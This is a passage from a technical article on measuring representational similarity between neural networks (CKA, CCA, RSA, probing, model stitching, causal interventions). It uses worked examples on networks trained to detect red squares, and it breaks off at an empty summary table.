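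*Soft Matching Distance* (Khosla and Williams, 2023) replaces one-to-one pairs with fractional matches, so it can also compare layers of different widths. Each of the N units in one layer distributes a share of 1/N among the M units in the other, each of which must receive 1/M in total. The shares are distributed to match the most similar units, which maximizes the weighted correlation if the units have equal variance. For (a, a, b) and (a, b), that correlation is 0.83, because the two copies of a have 2/3 of the total share but the single a can receive only 1/2, so the remaining 1/6 goes to b. Rotation still lowers the score, which remains 0.71 for (a, b) and its rotated version.

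Unit-matching scores share the main weakness of any comparison with another network, which is that they depend on how that network encodes the components. If the component-supervised layer mixes colour and shape in every unit, a label-only layer that mixes them in the same way scores 1, and one that gives each component its own unit scores lower. Correlating each unit of the component-supervised layer with colour and with shape shows whether it mixes them, and is worth doing before using a unit-matching score. Rotating one layer at random and recomputing the score is a useful control. The rotation leaves CKA unchanged, so any consistent drop in the matching score must come from the change in what individual units encode.

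### The case that hard tasks make the units agree

Yamins and Nayebi argue in *Contravariance Theory* that on hard tasks the choice between these scores matters much less than it seems. They define two kinds of agreement between layers, both based on the values before the nonlinearity. Weak alignment means an affine map (a linear map plus a constant) converts one layer's values into the other's without losing information. Strong alignment means each unit in one layer is a rescaled copy of a different unit in the other.

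Their first theorem shows that weak alignment at two adjacent layers can force strong alignment at the earlier one. For example, suppose that a and b vary continuously and the units are ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. A ReLU layer's response bends where a = 0 and where b = 0 if it receives (a, b), but where a = −b and where a = b if it receives the rotated version. An affine map can stretch or shift a response, but it cannot move a bend. If these bends carry through to the next layer, the two networks cannot be weakly aligned there. Networks that are weakly aligned at both layers must therefore have their bends in the same places, so their units match.

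The argument covers only units that the network uses. For a ReLU unit, this means that the inputs fall on both sides of its bend and that the next layer gives it some weight. The theorem puts a lower limit on the fraction of matched units:

$$\text{fraction of units matched}\ \ge\ \frac{m}{d}$$

where d is the number of units in the layer and m is the smallest number of used units with which any network of that architecture can reach a given loss. A task is hard for a layer if m is large.

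A second theorem states that if two networks are weakly aligned at a final layer, and no layer contains redundant units, they are strongly aligned at the earlier layers too, except for a vanishingly small set of possible weights. Yamins and Nayebi also prove approximate versions, but they do not calculate the constants for any real architecture. They leave open whether real networks have little enough redundancy and whether training could favour the exceptional weights.

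### Whether a single binary label is hard enough

The number of outputs does not decide whether a task is hard in this sense. A yes-or-no label can require many used units in early layers, where a network has to extract shapes from pixels. But once a layer receives a and b, with some variation around ±1, very little remains to be done. An AND label needs no bend at all, because a + b − 1 is positive only when both components are +1. XOR needs one:

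$$ab = 2\max(a+b,\,0)-(a+b)-1$$

In a layer of 512 units, the theorem then does not guarantee a match for any unit under AND, and guarantees a match for only one unit (0.2%) under XOR.

A shortcut can also lower the guarantee in early layers, because m depends on the solution that reaches the required loss with the fewest units. If counting red pixels is enough, m reflects the few units needed for counting and not the many needed for recognising squares. A researcher can put an upper limit on m by retraining the label-only network with a narrower layer. If the network still reaches the required loss with 8 units instead of 512, m is at most 8 and the guarantee covers at most 1.6% of the wider layer.

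Yamins and Nayebi expect m/d to be moderate or high in networks trained on broad image classification or language. Their evidence is indirect, since it rests on larger models continuing to improve, which suggests that they use the extra units. They advise experimenters to choose complex, natural tasks over simplified ones, which counts against relying on the theorem for red squares. Even on ImageNet, Li and colleagues found only partial agreement between units, which is compatible with the theorem but far from the ideal case.

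The comparison also pairs networks trained on different tasks, which is probably a bigger obstacle than hardness. The backwards argument starts from weak alignment at the end of both networks, but a label-only network ends in one value, and no affine map can convert "not a red square" into a particular colour and shape. Using only the label output of a component-supervised network doesn't fix the argument, because the units that serve its colour and shape outputs may then be redundant.

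The first theorem could still apply if a researcher found weak alignment at two adjacent hidden layers. But an affine map that loses no information means that anything linearly decodable from one layer is also linearly decodable from the other, so the researcher would know without the theorem that the label-only layer contains colour and shape. The theorem adds agreement between units, so if the units of the component-supervised network mix colour and shape, the matching units of the label-only network mix them too.

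## What a low score shows

A similarity score can be low even when both layers contain the component features. Those features may account for different amounts of variance in the two networks, one network may carry content that the other lacks, or the networks may compute the label through different intermediate features.

### The same components at different scales

Let a and b again be independent ±1 components. The layers (a, b) and (√10·a, b) differ only in the variance of a, which is ten times as large in the second layer.

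$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{10\times1+1\times1}{\sqrt{10^2+1^2}\times\sqrt{1^2+1^2}}=\frac{11}{14.21}=0.774$$

Each component has its own unit in both layers, and a linear probe recovers both components perfectly from either layer. CCA gives 1 because it ignores scale. But CKA gives 0.707 between (a, b) and a layer without b, so it barely distinguishes a small b from a missing one. RSA does no better. With squared distances and one input of each type, it gives 0.58 for the rescaled layer and 0.50 for the layer without b.

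The score can fall further with more components. If one layer encodes k components equally and a single component dominates the other layer, CKA approaches 1/√k, which is 0.32 for ten components. CKA can approach 0 if a different component dominates each layer, as in the *Contravariance Theory* example.

Murphy and colleagues point out that batch normalisation, which rescales each unit, changes how a network behaves, so it isn't obvious that a score should ignore rescaling. But a normalisation step that gives every unit the same variance would turn (√10·a, b) into (a, b), and the score would rise from 0.774 just before the step to 1 just after it.

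A trained network can stay accurate after a linear change to its activations that lowers CKA. *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations* (2021) reports an experiment that inserted a linear map between two halves of a trained ResNet. The map began as the identity, so at first it changed nothing. Training then adjusted only the map, to lower the CKA between its input and output activations while keeping the network's predictions the same. CKA fell below 0.7, with almost no change in accuracy. For comparison, pairs of separately trained ResNets joined by a linear map averaged 0.922. A linear map can't add information, so any feature a linear probe could read after the map was also linearly readable before it, despite the low score.

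### Content that only one network has

Suppose the label-only layer X contains the components exactly as the component-supervised layer Y does, along with other content that is uncorrelated with them. If S is the sum of the squared variances of the components and E is the same sum for the extra content, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+E/S}}$$

The score of 0.140 for L1 and C0 in the XOR example comes from S = 2 and E = 100, where the extra content is the label. How far the score falls depends on how the extra variance is spread. Each row of the table has two components with variance 1 and extra variance totaling 10.

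| Extra content | CKA |
|---|---|
| One direction with variance 10 | 0.140 |
| Ten directions with variance 1 each | 0.408 |
| A hundred directions with variance 0.1 each | 0.816 |

Normalised Bures similarity, the Procrustes-based score, is 0.408 in all three rows. A low CKA with a noticeably higher Bures similarity therefore suggests that one large direction is lowering the CKA. In a label-only network, that direction is most likely the label.

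Davari and colleagues produced an extreme case from real activations. They took the last hidden layer's activations from a CIFAR-10 network on 10,000 training images and found linear boundaries that separated the classes with about 91% accuracy. They then moved the activations for some images progressively farther in a direction that crossed none of these boundaries. The CKA between the original and altered activations quickly fell to about 0, although a single linear classifier could still classify both sets with over 90% accuracy. They made the change by hand, and they say many applications may never encounter some of the changes they studied.

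The extra content can also come from the images. *Task structure and nonlinearity jointly determine learned representational geometry* (2024) compared one-hidden-layer networks with different activation functions. Tanh networks tended to arrange inputs according to the target outputs, while ReLU networks kept more of the structure of the raw inputs. A label-only ReLU network may therefore have plenty of variance from size and position. If the component-supervised network used Tanh units, the difference in activation function alone could lower the score. Similarly, *Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) found that SVCCA and CKA scores between trained recurrent networks clustered by architecture on each of three tasks.

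Subtracting class means removes the extra label variance. To reduce the effect of size, position and background, a researcher can average each network's activations over many images of the same colour and shape, then compare the averages. In the red-square task this leaves only nine rows, one for each combination of colour and shape, so chance scores may be high and the shuffled baseline is essential.

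### Two hidden layers that compute XOR

Networks can also compute the same label from different intermediate features. Hermann and Lampinen illustrate this with two networks that compute the XOR of two binary inputs. In one, the two hidden units compute OR and AND, and the output is OR minus AND. In the other, each hidden unit detects one of the two input combinations for which XOR is 1, and the output is the sum of the two units.

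| p | q | OR, AND | p without q, q without p | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 |

The squared distances between inputs differ in only two of the six pairs:

| Pair of inputs | OR and AND | One unit per valid combination |
|---|---|---|
| 00 and 11 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 and 10 | 0 | 2 |
| Each of the other four pairs | 1 | 1 |

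Each value in one list is as far from 1 as the matching value in the other, but on the opposite side, so these networks had the RSA score of −1 given earlier. Their CKA was 0.2. With Euclidean distances instead, RSA is −0.79.

Both scores are low because the layers encode different information. Besides the label, the OR and AND layer encodes only the sum p + q, and the other layer encodes only the difference p − q. The sum and the difference are uncorrelated, so the canonical correlations are 1 (for the label) and 0. Neither layer fully encodes p. The inputs 01 and 10 produce identical activations in the OR and AND layer, so no probe, linear or not, can tell them apart. The same is true of 00 and 11 in the other layer. Each layer has a CKA of 0.632 with the component layer (p, q), and a researcher would be right to conclude that these layers only partly encode the components.

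That conclusion can fail in wide networks. Hermann and Lampinen suggest that a very large hidden layer probably contains units from both solutions but still favours one. Suppose one layer has three copies of the OR and AND pair and one copy of the other pair, and a second layer has the reverse. Both p and q can be decoded perfectly from each layer, yet the CKA between the layers is 0.714 and RSA on the four inputs is still −1. With many inputs of each type, RSA rises only to about 0.5.

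### How much freedom the hidden layer has

These examples show that networks can compute the same function with different hidden layers, but not how many such hidden layers there are or which ones training would produce. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2025) answers the first question completely, but only for networks with two layers of weights and no nonlinearity. In these networks, an input **x** produces the hidden activations W₁**x** and the output W₂W₁**x**, and training minimises the mean squared error. As in the argument for CCA, W₂ can compensate for any invertible linear change to the hidden layer, including the one in the reweighting example.

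Braun and colleagues derive formulas for all the weights that reach the lowest possible training error, and distinguish four classes of solution. "Size" in the table means the squared Frobenius norm. CKA is based on the similarity matrix, which contains the dot products between inputs.

| Class | What it minimises, besides the training error | Similarity matrix of the hidden layer |
|---|---|---|
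| General linear | Nothing | Almost free |
| Least-squares | The size of the combined map W₂W₁ | Almost free |
| Minimum representation-norm | The size of the hidden activations plus the size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |
| Minimum weight-norm | The size of W₁ plus the size of W₂ | Fixed by the training data |

Every least-squares solution is also a general linear solution. The least-squares condition only restricts how the network responds to input directions absent from the training data, so hidden activations for the training inputs can vary as much as they could without it. Braun and colleagues showed the extent of this variation by training a network to place 16 items in a hierarchy of living things and objects. They found weights that solved the task perfectly while the hidden activations formed a picture of an elephant.

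In the two minimum-norm classes, the hidden layer is fixed up to a rotation or reflection, which CKA ignores. Braun and colleagues call these representations task-specific, and the almost free ones task-agnostic. In the hierarchy task, the representation-norm solution represents items as more similar the closer they are in the hierarchy, while the weight-norm solution mixes this pattern with similarities between the inputs. The two solutions coincide if the inputs are whitened (uncorrelated and of equal variance).

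They then let the weights of several networks drift at random while keeping the training error at its minimum, and tracked the RSA scores between the networks. Scores involving a task-agnostic network rose and fell unpredictably, even when both networks computed the same function. Scores between task-specific networks stayed constant, but a representation-norm network and a weight-norm network did not match perfectly even when they computed the same function.

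Regression had a related problem. Task-agnostic hidden layers predicted other layers well, including layers in networks that computed a different function, because they also carried input directions irrelevant to the task. Task-specific layers predicted task-agnostic ones poorly.

### Which kinds of noise remove the freedom

Braun and colleagues next asked whether robustness would favour task-specific solutions. Input noise increases the expected error in proportion to the size of the combined map W₂W₁, so every least-squares solution is equally robust and the hidden layer remains almost unconstrained. Performance on a second dataset does not constrain the hidden layer either, because networks with the lowest possible error there can still be task-agnostic.

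Noise in the weights has a different effect. Errors in W₂ multiply the hidden activations, so large activations make them worse. Errors in W₁ pass through W₂, so large readout weights make those worse. With the noise in the two layers suitably scaled, the expected error is

$$\frac{1}{2P}\left(\lVert W_1X\rVert_F^2+\lVert W_2\rVert_F^2+c\right)$$

where P is the number of training inputs, X here holds the inputs as columns, and c doesn't depend on which solution the network uses. The minimum representation-norm solutions are exactly those that minimise this expression.

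The reweighting example shows why this removes the freedom. Multiplying a component's hidden activation by s means dividing its readout weight by s, so its contribution to the error is proportional to s² + 1/s², where s = 1 is the best scale. The sum is 2 at s = 1 and 10.1 at s = √10. Irrelevant content in the hidden layer also adds to the first term without helping the output.

A task-specific representation is specific to the outputs that a network learns, so in a label-only network it can leave out information about the components. Suppose the label is a + b. A linear label-only network that is as robust as possible to weight noise keeps only a + b in its hidden layer. A component-supervised network of the same kind keeps a and b equally, and the CKA between the two is 0.707. A task-agnostic label-only network could also keep a − b, and its CKA with the component-supervised network could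 be anywhere from nearly 0 to 1, depending on how much variance it gives a − b and irrelevant inputs. In this setting, robustness makes the score reproducible partly by removing component information that the label doesn't need.

### From linear networks to trained ones

A linear network cannot compute XOR, so these theorems do not cover the choice between XOR's two hidden codes. Braun and colleagues used simulations to test whether nonlinear networks can also have different hidden activations but make the same predictions. They trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden units on MNIST's handwritten digits, then altered its weights until the hidden activations for 1,024 training images resembled a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit did not change for any training image.

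They also applied four changes that leave the network's outputs on the training data exactly the same:

- multiplying a unit's incoming weights by a positive number and dividing its outgoing weights by the same number;
- adding units with random incoming weights and no outgoing influence;
- duplicating units and halving their outgoing weights;
- changing how the network responds to input directions absent from the training data.

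Across eight starting points, only the last change made the networks more sensitive to input noise. The other three made test error rise faster under weight noise, though duplicated units partly averaged the noise out. This fits the linear theory, but it is weaker evidence about similarity scores than it looks. CKA ignores duplication if every unit is duplicated equally, and rescaling if every unit is multiplied by the same factor, as the description of the experiment suggests. Only the added random units clearly change both the score and the sensitivity to weight noise.

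The elephant networks show that such solutions exist, but they don't show that ordinary training finds them. Braun and colleagues make no assumption about the learning algorithm and note that gradient descent may lead to solutions of the task-specific kind. *Proof of a perfect platonic representation hypothesis* (Ziyin and Chuang, 2025) gives a stronger reason to expect this. It covers deep linear networks trained by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which updates the weights from small random batches of data. Almost all the solutions with minimum error have mismatched hidden layers, but the paper proves that its model of SGD leads to solutions in which every hidden layer of one network matches every hidden layer of another, up to rotation and scale.

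The proof treats SGD as adding a small penalty on the size of the gradients. Rescaling two neighbouring layers in opposite directions leaves the error unchanged but changes this penalty, which has a single minimum. For a two-layer network with equal label noise in every output, the resulting condition matches the one for minimum representation-norm solutions, up to overall scale. In an experimental check reported in *Parameter Symmetry Potentially Unifies Deep Learning Theory* (2025), two deep linear networks trained separately on randomly transformed MNIST images became aligned in every pair of layers.

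According to Ziyin and Chuang, the match can break because of weight decay (a penalty on large weights), differences in the data, or training that stops short of a global minimum. They also predict that changing the labels breaks it, even if the change is an invertible linear map, which loses no information, but nobody has yet confirmed this by experiment. This prediction matters here because a label-only and a component-supervised network differ in their labels, and the red-square label discards most of the information about colour and shape. The theory therefore gives some reason to expect high scores between two networks trained on the same task, but none to expect them across the two kinds of network. Extending it to nonlinear networks is still an open problem.

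### When a low score counts as evidence

A low score is informative only if it would probably have been higher had the component features been prominent in the compared layer of the network trained only on the label.

**Networks trained on the same task should score high across seeds**, whether they were trained on the components or only on the label. If the component-supervised networks score low against one another, as networks trained on the same hard feature can, the label-only network has no stable pattern to match. If the label-only networks score low against one another, some may have learned the components and others not, which an average over them would hide.

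Unless the researcher has controlled for the label, its variance in one network can produce a low score. If the score stays low after the researcher subtracts class means, extra label variance is an unlikely explanation, provided the label doesn't share too much variance with the components.

**The components have a large variance in the component-supervised layer.** The CKA formula shows exactly why. Suppose squareness occupies one principal component of that layer, with size μ. Every term in the numerator of CKA is positive or zero, and the terms for squareness add up to μ times the variation that squareness explains in the label-only layer. A low total therefore limits how much it can explain:

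$$\text{variance share of squareness}\ \le\ \mathrm{CKA}\times\frac{\sqrt{\sum_j\mu_j^2}}{\mu\,\sqrt{D}}$$

where the μⱼ are the sizes of all the principal components of the component-supervised layer, and D is the effective dimension of the label-only layer. If colour and shape are correlated after the label is removed, the limit applies to the principal components that mix them. It holds for ordinary CKA, not the debiased version.

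For example, suppose the component-supervised layer has sizes 4, 4 and 2 after label control, one of the 4s being squareness, and the label-only layer has an effective dimension of 9. A score of 0.15 limits squareness to at most 7.5% of the label-only layer's remaining variance. If the component-supervised layer instead had a size of 1 for redness and 0.1 for squareness, the same score would allow squareness up to 50%, so it would give almost no information about shape.

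Even in the favourable case, a low score limits only the share of variance the features account for, not whether they can be decoded or whether the network uses them. Agreement across seeds doesn't rule out a difference in scale either, since every label-only network might give colour ten times the variance of shape. A high CCA score alongside a low CKA score suggests such a difference, as long as there are many more inputs than units.

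In the example, a researcher whose comparison meets all three conditions could report that, on these images and in this layer, squareness accounts for at most 7.5% of the label-only network's variance after the label is removed. They could also add that the label-only network does not arrange the images by colour and shape the way the component-supervised networks do. A low score cannot support the claim that the network did not learn shape, because that claim covers every layer and every readable form of the feature.

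## Tests that show whether the components are there

The tests below use the colour and shape of each image, so they can provide information about these components that a similarity score does not.

### Probing each layer with the label held fixed

Linear probes test the weakest claim, that a component is linearly decodable. They are worth running on every layer of the label-only network, since the last layer may encode little except the label.

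The first explanation to rule out is that a probe succeeds by using the label, which carries information about both components. In the red-square task, the label can be held fixed by probing for shape only among blue and green objects, and for colour only among circles and triangles. Every image in these sets is a "no", but the probed component can still take any of its three values, so chance accuracy is one in three.

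Holding one component fixed while probing for the other doesn't work when the label is an XOR. With b fixed at +1, a equals the label, so a probe for a would succeed on L0, which contains only the label. The precaution is also unnecessary for XOR, because the label alone predicts neither component.

The next comparison is with an untrained network of the same architecture. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, found that a probe's error on handwritten digits fell from 8% to 2% across untrained layers. Only accuracy above the untrained network's is evidence that training contributed.

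A control task, an idea from Hewitt and Liang (2019), replaces the real targets with random ones. The probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control is its selectivity. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses two versions that carry over well to coloured shapes:

- **One random target per group.** Give every blue square the same random target, every green circle another, and so on. If a probe learns this as easily as it learns shape, the layer makes almost any grouping readable, and its success with shape is nothing special. (Use several random assignments, since some will happen to resemble colour or shape.)
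- **Real targets, shuffled within a group.** Shuffle the shapes among images with the same label. A probe that still beats guessing on new images is exploiting how often each shape occurs, or a leak between the training and test images.

These controls catch mistakes. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) probed six language models for the colour of objects and counted a probe as right if the answer was among its top ten guesses, although there were only about eight colours to guess from. All six models scored at least 0.82, but the control probes did as well or better.

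The nearest experiment to a label-only comparison is in an appendix to *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026). Small four-layer networks read strings of nested brackets. Some learned to output the type of the innermost open bracket, and others how deeply the brackets were nested. Jiang then probed both groups for the bracket type, using strings in which bracket counts and recent symbols did not predict it. In the third layer, the probe was right 96% of the time for transformers trained on type and 54% for those trained on depth, where chance is 50%, and a nonlinear probe did no better.

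Nesting depth doesn't depend on bracket type, though, so type is not a component of that label. In a second experiment, which comes closer to testing for components, Jiang merged four types into two and trained networks on the merged label alone. Probes recovered the original four types with up to 59% accuracy in transformers and 51% in Mamba, a recurrent architecture, compared with 25% for guessing. Jiang had predicted that accuracy would stay below 30%. So a network trained on a coarse label can retain a good part of the finer distinction, but far from all.

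The first result did not hold in models with 1.4 billion parameters once Jiang compared them at equal task accuracy. Jiang also warns that a difference in training progress can look exactly like a difference in architecture, which is another reason to compare networks of similar accuracy.

*Before the Choice* (2026) credits Ravichander and colleagues (2021) with showing that probes can accurately decode properties a model doesn't need for its task, so a successful probe is not evidence that the model uses the property. *Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a failed probe is only weak evidence that the property is absent.

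### Testing the probe on combinations it has not seen

If the label-only network encodes shape in the same way for every colour, a shape probe trained on green objects should also work on blue ones. Every object in both sets has the label "no", so the label can't raise or lower the probe's accuracy.

Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, work out how the error depends on geometry. Take the change in activations from a circle to a square among green objects, and the same change among blue objects. Let α be the cosine of the angle between them. If the probe's readings are roughly normally distributed, its error on blue objects is about

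$$\Phi\!\left(-\frac{d}{2\sigma}\,\alpha\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, d is the distance between the average blue square and the average blue circle, and σ is the spread of blue images along the probe's direction. When d/(2σ) is 3, the error is 0.1% at α = 1, 6.7% at α = 0.5 and 50% at α = 0. Below zero, the probe is wrong more often than right.

For two binary components encoded symmetrically, the paper also gives

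$$\alpha=\frac{1-\nu}{1+\nu}$$

where ν is the variance of the XOR of the two components divided by the variance of the component being probed. In L1, the XOR is the label, with ten times the variance of a, so α = −9/11, or −0.82. A probe for a trained where b = +1 is therefore wrong on every input where b = −1, although a probe trained on all four types makes no errors. L0 gives the same result, because there the probe can only have learned the label. The held-out test can't tell these two layers apart, so it should follow the ordinary probe and not replace it.

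Scores can fall far below chance. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* (2026) trained a classifier on neurons' responses to the prey that a player was chasing, and it scored 0.26 when tested on responses to the other prey. Such a score means that the information is present but encoded in the opposite direction, and averaging it with scores from other splits would hide this.

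The formula for α also helps explain why linear probes can decode combinations of features that a model has no obvious use for. If the direction for a changes even slightly with b, their XOR is linearly decodable, given little enough noise. Linear probes on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model could detect whether exactly one of two unrelated properties held for a sentence, such as being attributed to Alice and containing a negation. A similar attempt on another model reached only 75%, so it is unclear how general the finding is. Nobody has settled whether such XORs are by-products of other computation or serve some purpose.

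Probe results need particular care when the label is the XOR of features a and b. Since b is then also the XOR of a and the label, a layer that carries a and the label could make b readable as a by-product. A useful control is to probe for an XOR unrelated to the task, such as "either a circle or in the left half of the frame, but not both". If that XOR is as readable as b, the probe result is much weaker evidence that the layer represents b.

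Yang, Saxe and Latham also derive how α changes as a linear network trains. If the network outputs shape and colour separately, α goes to 1. If it is trained on an XOR label, the XOR direction grows in their equations while the component directions don't change, so α moves towards −1. Their theory doesn't cover the red-square label, because a single AND output breaks the symmetry they assume. They also prove that two common nonlinearities lower α, and report the same pattern in large pretrained models. This is a reason to try the probe on each unit's value before its nonlinearity as well as after.

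Transfer can fail even when shape is present, as it does for a layer with one unit for each kind of image. Even if transfer succeeds, the network may not be able to handle combinations that were missing from its own training.

### Carrying a probe from one network to the other

The third test asks whether the label-only network encodes shape in a form that corresponds to the component-supervised network's:

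1. Train a probe for shape on the component-supervised layer Y, then freeze it. Call its weights **w**.
2. On one set of inputs, fit a linear map B that brings XB as close as possible to Y, where X is the label-only layer. Use only the activations for this, not the shapes.
3. On fresh inputs, apply the frozen probe to XB.
4. Measure its accuracy with the label held fixed, as before.

With an unrestricted least-squares map, this is less of a new test than it looks. The map is B = (XᵀX)⁻¹XᵀY, so the predictions on the fitting inputs are

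$$XB\mathbf{w}=X(X^{\top}X)^{-1}X^{\top}(Y\mathbf{w})$$

A researcher would get the same predictions by training a probe directly on X to match the outputs of the other network's probe. The test is therefore ordinary probing with training targets from the component-supervised network.

Two restrictions make this test more informative. The first is to allow only a rotation and a change of overall scale, so that the map can't amplify a faint direction until it matches. In the XOR example, a rotation maps L1 onto C0 well enough for the frozen probes to read both components perfectly, although the CKA between those layers was 0.140. A rotation from L0 to C1 transfers only the label, and the probes stay at chance. The second restriction is to leave some combinations, such as blue squares, out when fitting the map, then test it on those.

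The result to report is the frozen probe's accuracy, not how closely XB fits Y. Cloos and colleagues found that a high regression score did not guarantee that task information was encoded the same way as in the original data, even with regularisation and cross-validation.

### Model stitching

Stitching looks like a more thorough version of the same idea. The researcher joins the first layers of one network (the sender) to the last layers of another (the receiver) through a small trainable layer, freezes everything else, and trains that layer on the task. If the combined network does as well as the receiver on its own, people often conclude that the two networks encode similar information.

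Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025), in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead*, show that successful stitching does not prove that two networks represent the same information. They trained one network to recognise grey handwritten digits and another to recognise plain patches of colour that contained no digit. They then stitched the colour network into the digit network, using colour patches to train and test the stitch. The digit network was 99.0% accurate on digits, and the stitched network was 100% accurate on colours at every layer they tried. They also stitched ten clusters of random noise, in place of another network's activations, into a digit network with full success.

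If the sender's activations form ten clusters, a linear layer can move each cluster to where the receiver represents one of its ten classes. A yes-or-no label requires moving just two clusters, so successful stitching on the red-square label may show only that both networks compute the label.

*How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) traces the problem to training the stitch on the task, which produces activations unlike any the receiver normally gets. With this training, some layers scored as more similar to a given layer than that layer did to itself. The paper recommends fitting the stitch to the receiver's activations instead. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) argues that this can be too strict, because it also penalises differences that the receiver's later layers ignore, and proposes matching the activations of those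 later layers as well.

When stitching is used to test for colour and shape, being too lenient is probably a bigger risk than being too strict. The test passes the label-only network's early-layer activations through a stitch into the component-supervised network, then checks the colour and shape outputs for images labelled "no". The stitch is fitted to activations because training it on those outputs would turn it into another probe. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) suggests stitching from an untrained network, which shows how much the stitch learned by itself.

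### Removing or shifting a component

None of the tests so far can show that the network uses shape to produce the label. That takes an intervention.

To shift shape, take the average activations of blue and green squares, subtract those of blue and green circles, and add or subtract this difference while the network processes an image, much as Lampinen and colleagues did. Leaving out the red objects keeps the label out of the difference. The rule then makes four predictions:

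| Image | Shift | Predicted label |
|---|---|---|
| Red circle | Towards square | Changes to "yes" |
| Red square | Towards circle | Changes to "no" |
| Blue circle | Towards square | Stays "no" |
| Blue square | Towards circle | Stays "no" |

The first row is the hardest to satisfy by accident. A "yes" requires every component, so almost any damage to a red square's activations could turn it into a "no". *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* (2026) uses a similarly exact prediction. If a model counts stones using certain internal features, hiding k stones from it should lower its answer by exactly k.

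In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a language model's activations into thousands of features and removed those that both carried weight in a truth probe and strongly affected the model's answers. The effect was lopsided: on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "true" to "false" and only 4 changed the other way. Depending on how many features they removed, between 13% and 27% of answers flipped. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. They picked the first group partly for its effect on the answers, so its larger effect is expected, but the 6% suggests that a probe's weights alone are a poor guide to what the model uses. They also checked that the model still answered "true" or "false" every time, which can't be tested in a network with only two possible outputs.

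### When removal goes wrong

Removing a component is harder than shifting it. The usual method deletes the single direction identified by a probe. Jiang trained a fresh probe after each deletion, and in 58 of 60 cases its accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's. The information remained in other directions, so the effect of the deletion on task performance could not show whether the network needed it.

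Jiang's remedy is to keep finding and deleting directions until no linear probe beats chance, then compare the damage with that from deleting the same number of random directions. On two of the three tasks, deleting one direction had removed at most 4.9% of the model's advantage over guessing. Repeated deletion removed 78–98% in nine of ten cases, while random deletion removed at most 4%. But the deleted variable was the answer the networks had to give, so these results don't show how much a network depends on a component of its label. On the third task, deleting 100 of the 128 dimensions at random also did great damage.

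Removing a component completely causes another problem when the label correlates with it. Every red square is a square, so a probe for squares can beat chance as long as the label is linearly decodable. Deleting directions until the probe falls to chance must therefore delete the label too, and the network will fail whether or not it used shape. Choosing the directions from blue and green objects avoids this.

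A null result can also come from intervening too late. In L1, deleting a doesn't change the label unit, because an earlier layer has already combined the components. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, found a similar problem in image networks that count objects. In the last layer, a probe could read the count from the parts of the representation that correspond to the objects, but changing those parts had no effect on the answer. In the middle layers, changing them had a strong effect even though the probe did poorly. Tests should therefore intervene in every layer, including those where the probe is mediocre. Probe accuracy can also be a poor guide to which direction to change. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that in one vision-language model, the direction with the strongest effect separated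 two tasks with only 54% accuracy, while random directions averaged 82.5%.

The most troublesome failure is an intervention that gives the predicted answer for the wrong reason. Pushing activations outside their normal range can trigger computations that no real input would. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways of this kind in four language models. They knew which interventions relied on these pathways because the pathways were inactive on every ordinary test prompt.

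For pronoun gender, checking how far the altered activations lie from normal ones did worse than guessing at identifying the successes that came from a planted pathway. Interventions optimised to produce the desired answer were the most prone to succeeding this way, with 81–100% of their successes on that task going mainly through the more visible kinds of planted pathway. Liu and Chen had better results with a check further downstream. They limited each later unit to the range it takes on real inputs with the same output, and measured how much of the effect disappeared. This worked well when the pathway drove units outside their usual range, but was much less reliable when only the combination of values was abnormal.

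In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on units outside their range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% for one restricted type of intervention on one task. So the problem may be rare with simple shifts, but nobody can yet rule it out in a given network. It seems safest to base the shift on differences between real images, keep it no larger than the real gap between squares and circles, and compare it with random shifts of the same size.

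### Images on which the rule and the shortcut disagree

The last test checks whether the network's answers follow the rule on inputs where the suspected shortcut would give the opposite answer. It needs no activations, and there is a good case for running it first.

Smith and colleagues built suitable data from handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. In the original images, each digit always had the same background colour. Networks trained to use only the digit and networks trained to use only the colour were both over 98% accurate on these images, so their accuracy did not show which feature a network used. Testing on images that pair digits and colours at random distinguishes the two kinds of network.

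Slightly resized shapes are enough to test the red-pixel counter. If all the training shapes have the same width, a circle has 79% of the area of a square. A red circle 13% wider than in training therefore has as many red pixels as a red training square, and a red square 11% narrower has as many as a red training circle.

| Image | Answer from the rule | Answer from counting red pixels |
|---|---|---|
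| Red circle, 13% wider | No | Yes |
| Red square, 11% narrower | Yes | No |

Both rows are necessary because a network that outputs "no" for anything unfamiliar gets the first row right without recognising shapes. Including resized images on which the rule and the pixel count agree, such as a wider red square, also helps. If the network fails on those too, the change of size is the problem, and the test provides little evidence about the shortcut.

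Passing this test rules out only the shortcut that it opposes. A network that detects only red right-angled corners, for instance, would pass too.

### Combining the results

The table applies to one component in one layer. A "high" score is clearly above the untrained, shuffled and shortcut baselines. The probe column is "yes" if, with the label controlled for, the probe beats the untrained-network and random-target baselines. The intervention column is "yes" if the label changes in both directions as the rule predicts and random shifts of the same size don't have that effect. If the network follows the shortcut on the conflicting images, a "yes" in the intervention column needs rechecking.

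| Raw score | Label-controlled score | Probe | Intervention | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
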